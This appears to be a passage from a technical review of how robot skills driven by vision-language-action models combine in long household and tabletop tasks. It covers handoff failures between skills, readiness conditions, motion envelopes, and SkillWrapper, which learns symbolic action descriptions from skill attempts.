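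The tests took place in BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of everyday household activities in a realistic simulator. Its tasks are hard even for the best systems. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks robots by Q-score, which gives partial credit for the share of a task's goal conditions the robot meets. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* describes the 2025 competition's winning entry, which had a Q-score of 26% on 50 tasks.

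### A contract with an effect but no precondition

Rui and colleagues gave their robot nine skills, including move_to, pick_up_from, place_in and open_door. Each runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that receives camera images and a short instruction and outputs movements. The researchers trained an existing model, π0.5, on human demonstrations of all the skills, then trained six specialised versions for groups of skills such as grasping or opening and closing doors.

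A separate program, the harness, decides which skill to run. Each call to a skill is a contract with six entries:

$$s_t = (\text{name}, \text{args}, \text{prompt}, B_s, K_s, \phi_t)$$

The name might be pick_up_from and the argument a particular can. The prompt is the instruction the network receives. $B_s$ is the maximum number of simulator steps the skill may take, 800 for most skills. $K_s$ is the number of steps between progress checks, here 200. The postcondition $\phi_t$ is a sentence describing what should be true after the skill succeeds.

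The harness needs these checks because the networks give no reliable signal that they have finished. Each time, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that also accepts images, checks from the head and wrist cameras whether the postcondition holds. The harness moves on only if the answer is yes with a confidence above 0.6. Otherwise the skill continues until it runs out of steps, and the harness then tries again or makes a new plan.

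Unlike a STRIPS operator, the contract has no precondition. Rui and colleagues put part of the missing precondition into the previous skill's postcondition. For example, move_to counts as finished only when the target is within the arm's reach, because the next skill usually has to touch it.

### The same skills from two kinds of start

For the clean starts, the researchers restored the simulator to the moment at which a human demonstrator had begun the skill. The scenes were the same ones they used for the full tasks. The vision-language model judged each attempt and people reviewed its decisions:

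| Skill | Successes from clean starts |
|---|---|
| move_to | 27 of 35 (77%) |
| pick_up_from | 28 of 29 (97%) |
| place_in | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| place_on | 6 of 6 |
| open_door | 7 of 7 |
| close_door | 4 of 6 |
| turn_on_switch | 7 of 8 |

The robot then attempted ten household tasks three times each, with every skill starting where the last one had ended. A person watched the videos and counted how many steps of a reference plan the robot had completed. On average, it completed 19.5% of the steps, ranging from 50% for turning on a radio to zero for hiding Easter eggs. Hardly any attempts completed the whole task. In the round that the paper analyses in detail, turning on the radio was the only one of the ten tasks that the robot completed.

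To put an object in a container, the robot must move to the object, pick it up, move to the container and place the object inside. The product rule predicts how often all four skills will work:

$$0.771 \times 0.966 \times 0.771 \times 0.846 \approx 0.49$$

Most of the household tasks are much longer, so their near-zero success rate alone doesn't show a composition gap. The four rates above are equivalent to about 83.5% per step, which would give only an 11% chance of completing twelve steps in a row. The progress scores are more informative. At that per-step rate, a robot that stopped at its first failure should still complete about a third of a 12- to 14-step plan on average. This robot averaged 10.5% on the six tasks of that length, even though the harness allowed it to retry.

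The samples are small. A skill with a true success rate of 65% would still succeed in all seven trials about 5% of the time, so the perfect record for open_door is weak evidence that the skill is reliable. The success criteria also differ. A vision-language model and human reviewers judged the single skills, one person scored progress from video, and the simulator used predicates to check whether a whole task had succeeded.

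### Why the attempts failed

Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed attempts at skills in one round by cause, using the reasons that the vision-language model gave:

| Cause | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The gripper reaches the object but does not close on it or hold it | 31 |
| The robot reaches a handle, switch or button but does not operate it | 15 |
| The robot puts the object in the wrong position | 12 |
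| The target is out of view, or the robot picks the wrong one | 37 |
| The robot stops too far away for the next skill | 35 |

Only the last row describes a robot that failed to get into position for the next skill. Rui and colleagues also attribute the other failures to chained starts, because the same networks had worked from clean starts. The grasping results support this explanation best, since grasping failed 31 times here but only once in 29 attempts from clean starts.

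They also tested how much a stricter handoff helps. The robot solved none of the ten tasks when move_to counted as finished as soon as it reached the right area. It solved one, the radio task, when the target had to be within the arm's reach, but one extra success in ten could be luck. The stricter rule raised the number of attempts at moving from 74 to 99 and the number of failures to get into position from 23 to 35, because the harness now rejected positions it would have accepted before. The rule detected more bad handoffs, but the robot often could not correct them.

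Two of the researchers judged a sample of the attempts without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 21 of the attempts that the model had marked as failures, and confirmed 20 of them. This check doesn't show how often the model accepted a skill that had not worked, but other numbers in the paper suggest that it often did. In the task of bringing in wood, the model accepted 15 of 16 attempts at skills, yet the person scoring the videos credited the robot with only one or two of the plan's 13 steps in each round. Repeated steps and valid alternative plans could explain some of the difference. But if the model often accepted failed skills, some apparent failures of the next skill were undetected failures of the previous one.

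The paper's proposed remedy is to check a readiness condition along with the postcondition:

$$\phi_t \wedge \rho(s_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\rho$ depends on which skill comes next. Before pick_up_from, the object must be visible and within grasping distance. Before place_in, the robot must be holding the object, and the container must be within reach with its opening plausibly accessible. These conditions are effectively preconditions. Each type of skill has one template for them, so the nine skills need nine templates rather than one for every pair. Rui and colleagues have not tested the templates, which describe what a person thinks a skill needs and may not match what the network needs. SkillWrapper, by contrast, learns conditions from a robot's attempts.

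### Weaker skills under a different test

The case for a composition gap depends on the skills working well from clean starts, but another test in the same benchmark found much weaker skills. In *Behavior-Skill*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided 10,000 human demonstrations of 50 tasks into 235,492 single-skill examples and held back 500 demonstrations for testing. For each skill in those 500, they restored the simulator to the state just before the skill began and gave the robot up to twice as long as the human had taken. They used the simulator's predicates to judge whether the skill had worked.

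Ma and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 on these skills, and it completed 48.4% of them. GR00T N1.7, a robot model from Nvidia, completed 42.5%. Picking things up was among the weakest skills for both models, whereas Rui and colleagues had recorded 28 successes in 29 attempts. This may be because Ma and colleagues covered five times as many tasks and used a single network for all skills, while Rui and colleagues trained specialised networks for up to 200,000 further steps. A vision-language model may also be a more lenient test of success than a predicate.

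The difference matters because weak skills could produce low progress even if the handoffs caused no failures. If each skill worked 48.4% of the time, the product rule would predict 5% success on the four-skill errand, and a robot that stopped at its first failure would complete about 8% of a 12-step plan on average. If the skills in the handoff study were that weak, its progress score of 19.5% would not show a composition gap.

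Ma and colleagues also found that the same skill's success rate varied widely between tasks. In a closer look at 12 tasks, their robot opened doors 9% of the time when making popcorn and 78% when cooking hot dogs. Its success rate for placing an object inside something ranged from 15% to 88%. An action model with one description of open_door would make the same forecast for all these doors, so its forecasts would be wrong even from clean starts.

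They did not test chained starts, but for three tasks they did compare their results with those from the usual method of running each task from beginning to end. For washing a baseball cap, the robot completed 80% of the skills when each began from a restored state, but its Q-score on the full task was zero. Part of that difference arises because an early failure prevents the robot from reaching the later skills.

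### Returning the arm to its starting position

*VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* gives a cleaner measurement because it changes only the starting state and keeps the network and tasks fixed. Its main tests use LIBERO-Goal, a simulated tabletop where a π0.5 policy has ten skills, such as opening a drawer or pushing a plate. The researchers ran 64 ordered pairs of skills that act on different objects, ten times each.

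The skills succeeded 98.0% of the time from clean starts, but only 14.2% of the time when they began directly after another skill. Returning the arm to its usual starting position between the two skills raised the success rate to 82.8%. Most of the drop therefore came from the arm's position, which a symbolic model would normally leave out.

Robot researchers have worked on this mismatch since at least 2009, when George Konidaris and Andrew Barto introduced skill chaining. Their agent first learned a skill that reached the goal and estimated the states from which that skill could start. It then learned another skill to reach those states, and repeated the process until the chain extended back to its starting point. In the terms of the earlier theory, the agent learned each skill so that it would end inside the next one's initiation set.

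*BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes later methods for improving the handoff between skills. Some trained the later skill on the states in which the earlier one ended, but the range of states it had to handle could grow with each skill added to the chain. Others trained the earlier skill to end in states that suited the later one, or added a small transition policy to move the robot between the two.

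*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) uses the approach of training the later skill on the earlier one's results:

1. Train a skill by reinforcement learning from its current set of starting states.
2. Run the trained skill many times and save the complete simulator state whenever it succeeds.
3. Train the next skill from states drawn at random from the saved ones.

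An accurate forecast for the chain would multiply the success rates measured from these saved states. But each skill learns to follow a particular predecessor and may fail after a different one. Retraining for every order of skills would give up the main advantage of an action model.

### A potato in the bowl

A skill can fail even when the arm starts in a familiar position, if the previous skill has changed something else in the scene. In an example from *BOSS*, a robot puts a potato in a bowl and then moves the bowl to a cabinet. The robot learned to move the bowl from demonstrations in which it was always empty, so the sight of the potato can make the policy fail. Yang and colleagues call this observation space shift.

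They define observation space shift using action models. A predicate is irrelevant to a skill if it appears in neither the skill's preconditions nor its effects. Whether the potato is in the bowl is irrelevant to moving the bowl, so the action model predicts that the skill will work either way. Observation space shift occurs when a change in an irrelevant predicate makes a visual policy perform worse.

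This violates the assumption that preconditions are complete, because the policy works only when the bowl is empty, which the task itself doesn't require. Adding "the bowl is empty" as a precondition would correct the prediction, but the model would no longer yield a plan for getting the potato into the cabinet unless the robot could move the empty bowl first and add the potato afterwards.

BOSS tests 44 single skills, each in its original scene and again with one irrelevant change. The four policies are three small networks trained by imitation and a larger pretrained model, OpenVLA. Depending on the policy, between 50% and 68% of the skills did worse after the change. The paper's headline figures are average drops of 67%, 35%, 34% and 54%, but these averages include only the skills that got worse. Success rates vary from run to run, so some skills would appear to get worse even if the change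 had no effect. The averages therefore exaggerate the typical loss.

The benchmark also has ten chains of three skills, and the arm returns to a neutral position after each skill. Yang and colleagues compared each chain's success rate with the product of its skills' clean-start success rates, and most chains fell far below that product.

More varied training data did not solve the problem. The researchers replayed the original demonstrations in 1,727 altered scenes and kept the replays that still worked, which gave them 57,000 demonstrations instead of 2,000. On the altered test scenes, one policy improved from 25% to 31%, OpenVLA stayed at 54%, and the other two fell from 67% to 54% and from 74% to 64%.

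### Seeing a drawer and hitting it

A changed scene can make a policy fail because it looks different or because objects are in the robot's way. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* separates these effects in handoffs where the arm has already returned to its starting position. When the researchers hid the displaced objects from the cameras but left them where they were, success rose only from 82.8% to 84.5%, which could be chance. Putting the objects back where they belonged raised success to 92.8% and cut the share of attempts with a collision from 17.8% to 2.0%.

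The clearest case is pushing a plate after opening the middle drawer. The arm hit the open drawer in all ten attempts, whether or not the cameras could see it. With the drawer closed, all ten attempts succeeded. π0.5 repeats its usual movement even when something blocks the way.

This does not refute BOSS, whose smaller policies may be more sensitive to appearance, but it may explain why the extra data in BOSS helped so little. Every new demonstration repeated an old movement in a scene where that movement still worked, so none taught the robot to go around an obstacle.

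A general precondition such as "the drawer is closed" would be too strict, because the open middle drawer badly affected only five of the nine skills that could follow and left three almost untouched. Which skills it blocks depends on the path that the arm takes. The researchers therefore measured those paths. They divided the space around the robot into 1 cm cells and recorded which cells the arm, the gripper and any carried object passed through in $N$ successful runs of skill $k$:

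$$E_k(x) = \frac{\text{number of runs that passed through cell } x}{N}$$

A skill's envelope is a map of the cells the skill passed through in its runs. The robot treats a skill as blocked if a displaced object occupies any cell that the skill passed through in at least 5% of those runs. Each envelope came from 37 to 89 successful runs from clean starts, without testing pairs of skills.

The envelopes can be used to predict whether untried handoffs will succeed. On handoffs from predecessor skills left out of the fitting, a forecast based on envelopes scored 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a forecast based on past results for pairs of skills scored 0.61. In another test, envelopes scored 0.90 and the best of three vision-language models scored 0.79. The vision-language model detected the open drawer but not the path the arm would take, so it predicted that nearly every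 skill would fail.

The envelopes also helped the robot complete longer chains. On 128 chains of three or four skills involving drawers, the robot succeeded 29.7% of the time when it ran the skills in random order and returned its arm each time. Using the envelopes to choose the order and clearing obstacles before each skill raised this to 93.8%. The clearing relied on ordinary code. When asked to close an open drawer, π0.5 succeeded once in 280 attempts, while a program of about 30 lines succeeded 98.6% of the time. All of these results come from simulation, where depth measurements are cleaner than a real camera's.

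### When the planner chooses the skills

The two-skill tests give the robot the correct next instruction, but a household robot also has to choose it. *RoboHiMan* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well robots choose instructions and carry them out, using ten single skills, such as opening a drawer or putting a box in a cupboard, and twelve tasks that combine them. Many of the test scenes had unfamiliar colours, textures, lighting or camera positions.

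With only the instruction for the whole task, none of the four policies completed more than 0.6% of the combined tasks. The researchers then added a rule-based planner, which supplied the correct next instruction as the robot completed each stage. The table gives results with this planner. The forecast is a rough application of the product rule, which gives every skill the policy's average success rate and counts two to five skills per task:

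| Policy | Single skills | Forecast for combined tasks | Combined tasks | Combined tasks after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-2 | 59.0% | 24% | 28.1% | 39.5% |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 75.9% | 46% | 0.4% | 33.5% |
| π0 | 46.3% | 13% | 0% | 6.5% |
| π0.5 | 50.2% | 16% | 0% | 10.5% |

The policies in the first three columns of results trained only on single skills in ordinary scenes. The extra training added altered scenes and demonstrations of four of the twelve combined tasks.

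RVT-2 completed combinations of skills about as often as the product rule predicts. 3D Diffuser Actor was better at the single skills but almost never completed a combination. Both policies used the same planner on the same tasks, so the size of the gap between predicted and actual success depends on the policy. Someone choosing between them by single-skill tests would have picked the one that did worse on combinations.

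Choosing the sequence of skills was a separate weakness. When a trained vision-language model replaced the rule-based planner, RVT-2's success on combined tasks fell from 39.5% to 1.3%. On a real robot, the rule-based planner raised π0.5's success on combined tasks from 17.5% to 47.5% in undisturbed trials.

RoboHiMan took its basic tasks from *DeCo* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which shows that a good planner and careful transitions can close much of the gap between performing single skills and chaining them. DeCo cuts demonstrations into skills each time the gripper has closed on an object and opened again. GPT-4o then chooses a sequence of these skills for a new task. Between skills, a motion planner finds a collision-free path from the end position of one to the predicted starting position of the next.

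Three policies that had practised only the ten single skills completed almost none of the twelve combined tasks without DeCo. With it, they did much better, though by very different amounts:

| Policy with DeCo | Single skills | Forecast for combined tasks | Combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-2 | 86.8% | 67% | 66.7% |
| ARP | 91.7% | 78% | 58.1% |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 96.0% | 89% | 21.5% |

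By the same rough forecast, RVT-2 again has no gap and 3D Diffuser Actor has the largest gap. Chen, Yin and colleagues report that GPT-4o produced correct plans for tasks such as dropping rubbish into a dustpan and then sweeping, but that ARP and 3D Diffuser Actor had trouble interpreting the unfamiliar scenes.

Training on single skills also worked better here than training on combinations. A version of RVT-2 trained on six of the combined tasks succeeded on 30.0% of the other six, compared with 83.9% for the version with DeCo. Training on combinations worked better in the language-model experiments with string functions, but there the model had to work out how to combine the functions itself, whereas DeCo uses a planner to combine skills.

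On a real robot, DeCo raised RVT-2's success rate on nine new tasks from zero to 53.3%. But DeCo cannot recover if someone moves the target object. It treats a skill as complete when the gripper reaches an expected position, and it stops if the gripper never gets there.

### Skills that see only what they need

Engineers can give a policy the same input for different scenes instead of training it on every possible scene. *Compose by Focus* (Qi, Chen and Yang, 2025) does this with a scene graph, a small network of the objects that matter for the current skill and the relations between them. A vision-language model names the relevant objects, and another program finds their shapes in the camera image. The policy receives the graph but not the image, so an unrelated vegetable on the table does not change its input.

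They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations of each of 13 skills, always in isolation, and then tested combinations in more crowded scenes. All the policies could use the same kind of high-level planning. These are averages over five sets of tasks:

| Policy | Single skills | Share of skills completed in combined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy (camera images) | 100% | 21% |
| DP3 (3D points) | 96% | 28% |
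| π0 (pretrained on many robots) | 78% | 30% |
| Scene graph | 97% | 86% |

The last column gives credit for each completed skill, so the robot's success rate on whole tasks was lower than these figures. Still, the scene-graph policy's score dropped far less than the others', which is good evidence that irrelevant objects caused much of the drop in the other policies.

The method depends on choosing the relevant objects correctly. In one task, a stick lies where the robot would pull a cube, and the graph has to include the stick so that the robot can go around it. Leaving it out would repeat the mistake with the open drawer, which stopped the arm whether or not the cameras could see it. Choosing the objects for the graph is therefore much like writing the skill's preconditions.

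Yue Yang, who led the work on BOSS, also led *LiLo-VLA* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which handles obstacles separately by dividing every skill into two parts. A conventional motion planner moves the gripper around obstacles to a fixed position relative to the target. A neural policy then does the part that needs contact, such as grasping. Its only visual input is the image from the wrist camera, with black rectangles covering the other objects. Training included similar rectangles and slightly wrong starting positions, so neither is new to the policy during a task.

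This makes the start of each skill in a chain resemble a clean start. The motion planner returns the arm to a familiar position wherever the last skill left it, and the rectangles hide most of what has changed. After each skill, a geometric check tests whether it had its intended effect. If a grasp fails, the robot tries again from the approach position. If a placement fails, the robot treats the object as dropped and goes back to picking it up.

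On 21 simulated tasks with up to 16 skills in various orders, LiLo-VLA succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 28% for π0.5 and 2% for OpenVLA-OFT. On eight real tasks, it succeeded in 85% of trials. The comparison does not show how much each part of LiLo-VLA contributed, because it had a motion planner and could retry, while the other two systems ran their policies directly. But LiLo-VLA could not have succeeded 69% of the time on tasks this long if each skill had failed after another as often as in the two-skill tests without an arm reset.

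### Replacing one skill in a working chain

If skills combine as an action model assumes, an engineer should be able to replace one with a better version without retesting everything. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, tested this with a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole. They divided the task into reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, and trained four versions of each phase's network that differed only in random seed.

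Using one chain's version of the reaching network in the other three chains raised their success rates from 16% to 68%, from 19% to 74% and from 31% to 77%. Replacing it in its own chain lowered success from 71% to between 12% and 40%. Success depended mainly on which version of the reaching network a chain used, and much less on the networks that followed it.

A quick test of each network alone predicted this well. The good reaching network scored 88%, while no other network for any phase scored above 32%. Of 48 decisions about whether to accept a replacement, 75% were right when based on the solo scores. Running the full chain only when two solo scores were close raised this to 81%, with half as much testing as running every chain.

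However, Qin and colleagues let each network control the robot for the entire task, so the solo score measures success at the whole task, not at reaching from a clean start. The "reaching" network put the peg in the hole without any help 88% of the time, compared with 71% when it was chained with the other three networks. Its success is better evidence that one network had learned most of the task than that four separate skills combine predictably. The pattern appeared in only two of the seven tasks, peg insertion and door opening. In four of the others no network could succeed alone, and in the remaining one every network did.

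## SkillWrapper, a system that learns action descriptions for robot skills

In the household experiments, researchers had to identify the fact an action model had left out, such as an open drawer or a potato in a bowl. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for such facts automatically. The robot tries its skills and records an image before and after each attempt. When a skill works once and fails another time, and the action model does not account for the difference, a foundation model (a large general-purpose network, here OpenAI's GPT-5) compares the images and suggests a new predicate.

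SkillWrapper treats the skills as black boxes. It is given each skill's name and the types of object the skill acts on, and it can detect whether an attempt succeeded. It is given no predicates, operators or practice tasks. Under the 2018 theory, sufficient symbols could already be derived from skills, but they were unnamed sets of sensor readings that applied to one room. SkillWrapper's predicates are short English descriptions that apply to any object of the right type, so a model learned in one scene can be used in another.

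### Choosing what to try

Random actions rarely produce the situations a robot needs to learn from. In the simulated kitchen that Yang and colleagues used, for example, cooking works only when the patty is on the stove and the robot's hand is empty. SkillWrapper therefore prompts GPT-5 to propose five sequences of at least 15 skills each, and to violate the skills' preconditions occasionally. The system gives each sequence two scores, called balance and coverage.

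For balance, the system simulates the sequence with its current action model and finds $\hat{r}$, the share of skills that the model predicts will succeed. The score compares this with a target $r^*$:

$$b = -|\hat{r} - r^*|$$

If the model predicts 12 successes in 15 and the target is 0.5, the score is −0.3. A target of 0.5 produces many failures to compare with successes. Raising the target to 0.9 produces more data about what the skills change.

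For coverage, the system keeps a table $Q$ of how often each skill has directly followed each other skill. It calculates the entropy $H$ of these counts, which is highest when all pairs are equally common, and scores a sequence by how much it would raise the entropy:

$$c = H(Q') - H(Q)$$

Here $Q'$ is the table after adding the new sequence. Pairs matter because one skill's effects are often another skill's preconditions, and the robot can't discover such a link if it never runs the two together. The system discards any sequence that another one matches or beats on both scores, then picks one of the rest at random.

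### A new predicate for stacking

One robot in the experiments has a Stack skill that puts an object on a plate but fails if the plate is dirty. Suppose the vocabulary so far contains only gripper_empty and holding, and the robot has stacked a bowl on a clean plate but failed to stack it on a dirty one. Both attempts began in the same symbolic state, with the robot holding the bowl, so the model predicts success for both.

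1. The system detects that a successful and a failed attempt at the same skill both satisfy the skill's preconditions.
2. GPT-5 receives the images taken before the two attempts, along with their outcomes, and proposes one predicate that tells them apart. In this case it is plate_is_dirty, which is true when food traces are visible on the plate.
3. GPT-5 judges from the recorded images where the new predicate holds, and the system learns its operators again with the predicate included.
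4. The system checks how many of the recorded attempts the new operators classify correctly. It keeps the predicate if the share exceeds a threshold, which was 50% for the real robots and 60% in simulation.
5. Stack now has the additional precondition that the plate is not dirty.

The new predicate also improves the description of the Wipe skill. Previously, the vocabulary could not express any effect of wiping a plate with a sponge, but now wiping makes plate_is_dirty false. A planner can therefore find a plan that consists of picking up the sponge, wiping the plate, putting the sponge down, picking up the bowl and stacking it, even if the robot has never tried that sequence.

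Another check looks for a successful and a failed attempt that produced the same symbolic change. It finds effects that no other skill depends on. For example, nothing the robot does later requires peanut butter on the bread, so no failed precondition would reveal that Spread puts it there. Most predicates came from the precondition check, which can also discover facts that no skill changes, such as full(cup). The procedure tested by Oddi and colleagues would miss such facts.

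The threshold for keeping a predicate is low. The way operators are relearned ensures that they cover almost every successful attempt, so if most attempts succeeded, even a useless predicate would usually pass.

### Grouping attempts into operators

SkillWrapper first replaces particular objects with placeholders. Then, as Silver and colleagues did with demonstrations, it groups a skill's successful attempts by their symbolic effects and keeps the starting facts shared within each group as preconditions. In an example from the paper, picking a bottle off a table and picking an apple off a table have the same effects, so they form one group, whose operator requires the object to be on a table. A third attempt, which picks up a bottle that was not on a table, goes into a separate group because it does not make "on the table" false. The skill therefore gets two operators.

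If a group contains few attempts, a coincidence can end up as a precondition. For example, one robot's learned operator for Spread requires the robot to be holding the peanut butter jar. That robot can't let go of the jar after picking it up, and it must hold the jar to scoop, so it was holding the jar whenever it spread anything. The extra precondition does no harm there, but it would rule out valid plans for a robot that can put the jar down.

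The first version of the system had very little data for each operator. In a workshop paper also called *SkillWrapper*, Yang, Raman and colleagues gave a simulated robot three skills for moving objects between pieces of furniture. From 40 attempts, 24 of them successful, the system learned ten operators, or one for every two or three successes. It then produced a plan in which, as printed, the robot takes a vase to the dining table and puts it down on the sofa. This may be a misprint, but an incorrect operator could produce the same plan.

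### What the theorems guarantee

Yang and colleagues call a model correct if, for every skill, it identifies exactly the states from which the skill succeeds and exactly the states that count as success. They prove that any correct model learned by SkillWrapper is sound and complete. They prove soundness by induction, as Lifschitz did. To prove completeness, they take any sequence of skills that works and show that each step has a matching operator.

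The definition of soundness leaves out plans that pass through a state where two operators for the same skill apply but predict different effects. The kitchen model printed in the paper has three operators for picking something up: from a station such as the stove, from a stack, and from an unspecified place. The last requires little more than an empty hand and an object with nothing on top, so it applies whenever either of the others does. The guarantee therefore excludes nearly every plan in which the robot picks something up. A planner could use this third operator to take a patty off the stove, and the model would still list the patty as on the stove.

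Another theorem says that once the system has resolved every contradictory pair of attempts, the model agrees with all the data collected so far. The convergence theorem extends this to new data. In its simplest form, after $K$ sequences of skills,

$$P(\text{average error} > \epsilon) \le |\mathcal{H}|\, e^{-K\epsilon}$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of models the system could possibly learn. A particular model with an average error above ε has a probability of at most $e^{-K\epsilon}$ of fitting all K sequences by luck, and multiplying by the number of models covers all of them. As K grows, the bound goes to zero.

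The bound is little help in judging how much data a real robot needs, because the number of possible models, $|\mathcal{H}|$, is enormous. One of the robots had five skills, five objects and six learned predicates, and it ran three sequences. With the paper's estimate of $|\mathcal{H}|$, guaranteeing an average error below 10% would take about $3 \times 10^{75}$ sequences. Allowing at most two operators per skill, the maximum in that robot's learned model, lowers this to somewhat more than 16,000.

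The theorem also averages the error over the kinds of attempts the robot makes while exploring. A planner searches for sequences that the model predicts will work, and it may find one that depends on a rare mistake in the model. Even if the errors were spread evenly, a model that was wrong about 5% of steps would be right about every step of a 15-step plan less than half the time.

These results assume that skills are deterministic, so the same starting state always leads to the same outcome. A robot that sometimes grasps a cup by the rim and sometimes by the side from the same starting state violates this assumption, although some methods for studying black-box agents do learn probabilities. The convergence theorem also requires a finite set of possible models and correct labels from the foundation model. In the experiments, incorrect labels caused many of the failures.

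### Burgers in a simulated kitchen

Yang and colleagues tested SkillWrapper in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen with five skills (pick, place, stack, cut and cook) and six objects, including a patty, lettuce and a stove. Each problem consisted of an image of the starting state and an image of the goal. There were 20 easy problems that needed up to 7 steps, 20 hard ones that needed up to 15, and 10 that were impossible, such as rearranging a stack with nowhere to put things down in the meantime. A method passed an impossible problem by returning no plan. SkillWrapper had five rounds of exploration with 15 skill executions each. The results are averages over five runs:

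| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper without balance and coverage scores | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| Simulator's own predicates, learned operators | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| Foundation model that chooses each action directly | 46% | 14% | 20% |
| Foundation model that invents predicates in batches | 23% | 2% | 63% |
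| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |

The scores on impossible problems mean little by themselves. Random exploration also recognized 100% of them, because it learned so few operators that the planner found almost no plans for any problem. SkillWrapper's 100% is more impressive because it also solved 74% of the easy problems. ViLa, a method in which a foundation model chooses actions directly, usually tried to carry out impossible requests. It also repeated skills that had just failed and sometimes failed to detect that it had reached the goal.

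The balance and coverage scores made no clear difference on easy problems, but two of the five runs without them missed important predicates. Without the scores, success on hard problems averaged 24%, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

The poor result for the simulator's own predicates is surprising, because this method was always given the true symbolic state and did not have to interpret images. The eight predicates distinguish every simulator state, but none of them means "nothing is on top of this object", which is a precondition for picking the object up. As a result, the planner tried to pull items from the bottom of a stack. The missing fact follows from the others, because an object is clear if no other object is on it, but the learned preconditions are plain lists of facts and cannot express "no other object". A vocabulary can therefore identify every state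 and still be unsuitable for writing an action model.

Adding predicates can also make a model worse. SkillWrapper once invented on_cutting_board, which its other predicates nearly covered already. The new predicate split the attempts into smaller groups, which had too few examples to rule out coincidental preconditions. The problem was worse for the batch method because it kept proposing predicates whether or not the model needed them. Its preconditions became so specific that the planner rejected most plans that would have worked.

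### Why the expert's operators fail too

The expert's operators missed 19% of the easy problems and 42% of the hard ones. Yang and colleagues say that misread images are a common cause of failure. Before the planner can start, GPT-5 has to determine from an image which predicates are true, and a single mistake can make a solvable problem look unsolvable or produce a plan that fails.

The number of plans each method tried supports this explanation. Each method could try up to ten plans per problem, and an unsolved problem evidently counted as ten in the reported averages. For the expert's operators on hard problems, the unsolved 41.9% alone would give an average of 4.2, which is the reported figure. So when these operators solved a hard problem, they almost always did so with the first plan. Misread images would produce this pattern, because every new plan starts from the same incorrect description.

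The expert also used one predicate inconsistently. By definition, obj_free means that an object has nothing on top of it. But the operators make obj_free false whenever the robot is holding the object, and require it to be false before the robot can put the object down. If a problem starts with the robot holding a bun, GPT-5 will probably report correctly that nothing is on top of the bun, and no operator will then let the robot put it down.

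SkillWrapper's version of this predicate, top_surface_clear, stays true while the robot holds an object, as its definition implies. Yang and colleagues suggest a foundation model may be better at applying predicates it has written itself. This could help explain why SkillWrapper beat the expert's operators on a real robot.

### Two real robots

A Franka robot arm had five skills (pick, place, stack, pour and wipe) and five objects: a mug, a teapot, a plate, a bowl and a sponge. SkillWrapper explored three scenes, each with some of the objects and fewer than ten possible symbolic states. Yang and colleagues then used the learned model in a scene with all five objects and 34 possible states.

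In the training scenes, SkillWrapper solved about three-quarters of the problems, compared with 67% for the expert's operators. In the larger scene, SkillWrapper tried an average of 4.0 plans per problem, which means it solved at least 60% of the problems if an unsolved one counts as ten plans. The expert's operators averaged 5.3 plans and solved 53%. SkillWrapper recognized 67% of the impossible problems, and the expert's operators recognized 47%. These differences could be due to chance, since there were five problems of each kind and three runs. The result in the larger scene is still good evidence that the learned descriptions combine, because the planner used them in a scene the robot had never explored.

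Most of the robot's remaining failures happened because GPT-5 misjudged two of the six predicates, gripper_empty and holding. On the images that Yang and colleagues checked by hand, it was only 60% right about these two and always right about the other four. The two errors usually occurred together and accounted for all the planning failures. GPT-5 made both when judging the sponge, probably because the sponge's colour was too close to the background. It made no mistakes from a closer camera position, so the original camera angle would have lowered the scores of a perfect action model too.

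The other robot had two arms and made peanut butter sandwiches with six skills and three objects. Some of its actions were irreversible, which made exploration harder because one mistake could end a sequence. For example, the robot could not pick up the knife again after dropping it on the table. SkillWrapper improved with each round and overtook all the other methods within five. GPT-5's labels were more reliable here, with 98.5% correct. It was least accurate on the predicate for whether the knife was coated in peanut butter, at 88%.

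### Comparison with Pix2Pred

*From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) introduced Pix2Pred, another system in which a foundation model suggests predicates from images. As Yang and colleagues describe it, Pix2Pred collects a pool of candidate predicates and chooses among them by hill climbing, a search that repeatedly makes small changes and keeps the ones that help. Its designers also give it information that SkillWrapper doesn't receive: the predicates needed to state the goals, the correct places for those predicates in partly written operators, and a set of training tasks. SkillWrapper invents a predicate only when two attempts contradict its current model.

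That makes SkillWrapper easier to use with unfamiliar skills but does not show that its method of choosing predicates is better. Yang and colleagues did not run Pix2Pred itself. The batch method in the kitchen results is their closest adaptation of it, but it lacks the goal predicates and training tasks that Pix2Pred was designed to use, so its 2% on hard problems should not count as Pix2Pred's score.

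### From five skills to a trained policy

An expert can quickly write operators for five or six skills and a few objects, so a system like SkillWrapper would be most useful for much larger sets of skills. Nobody has shown that it works at that scale. More predicates require more labels for every image, and a plan can fail if one label is wrong. All the experiments took about 9,300 calls to GPT-5 and cost $96.59, so the cost of the foundation model is not a serious obstacle. Newer models may also label the images more accurately.

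A greater limitation is that none of the skills on the real robots was a neural policy. Engineers built them from motion planning and recorded movements. Such skills should have less trouble than π0.5 did when starting from where the previous skill ended. Yang and colleagues show that a system can learn action descriptions without access to the skills' internal workings, but not that a trained policy's skills are regular enough to have accurate descriptions.

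SkillWrapper avoids some of the conditions that matter for trained policies. Its instructions to GPT-5 rule out predicates about reachability or alignment with the gripper, because these are hard to judge from an image. Yet Rui and colleagues included reach among the readiness conditions they proposed for their household robot. A predicate such as drawer_open would be allowed, and SkillWrapper could learn from enough failures which skills an open drawer blocks. The envelopes in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* needed only successful runs for this.

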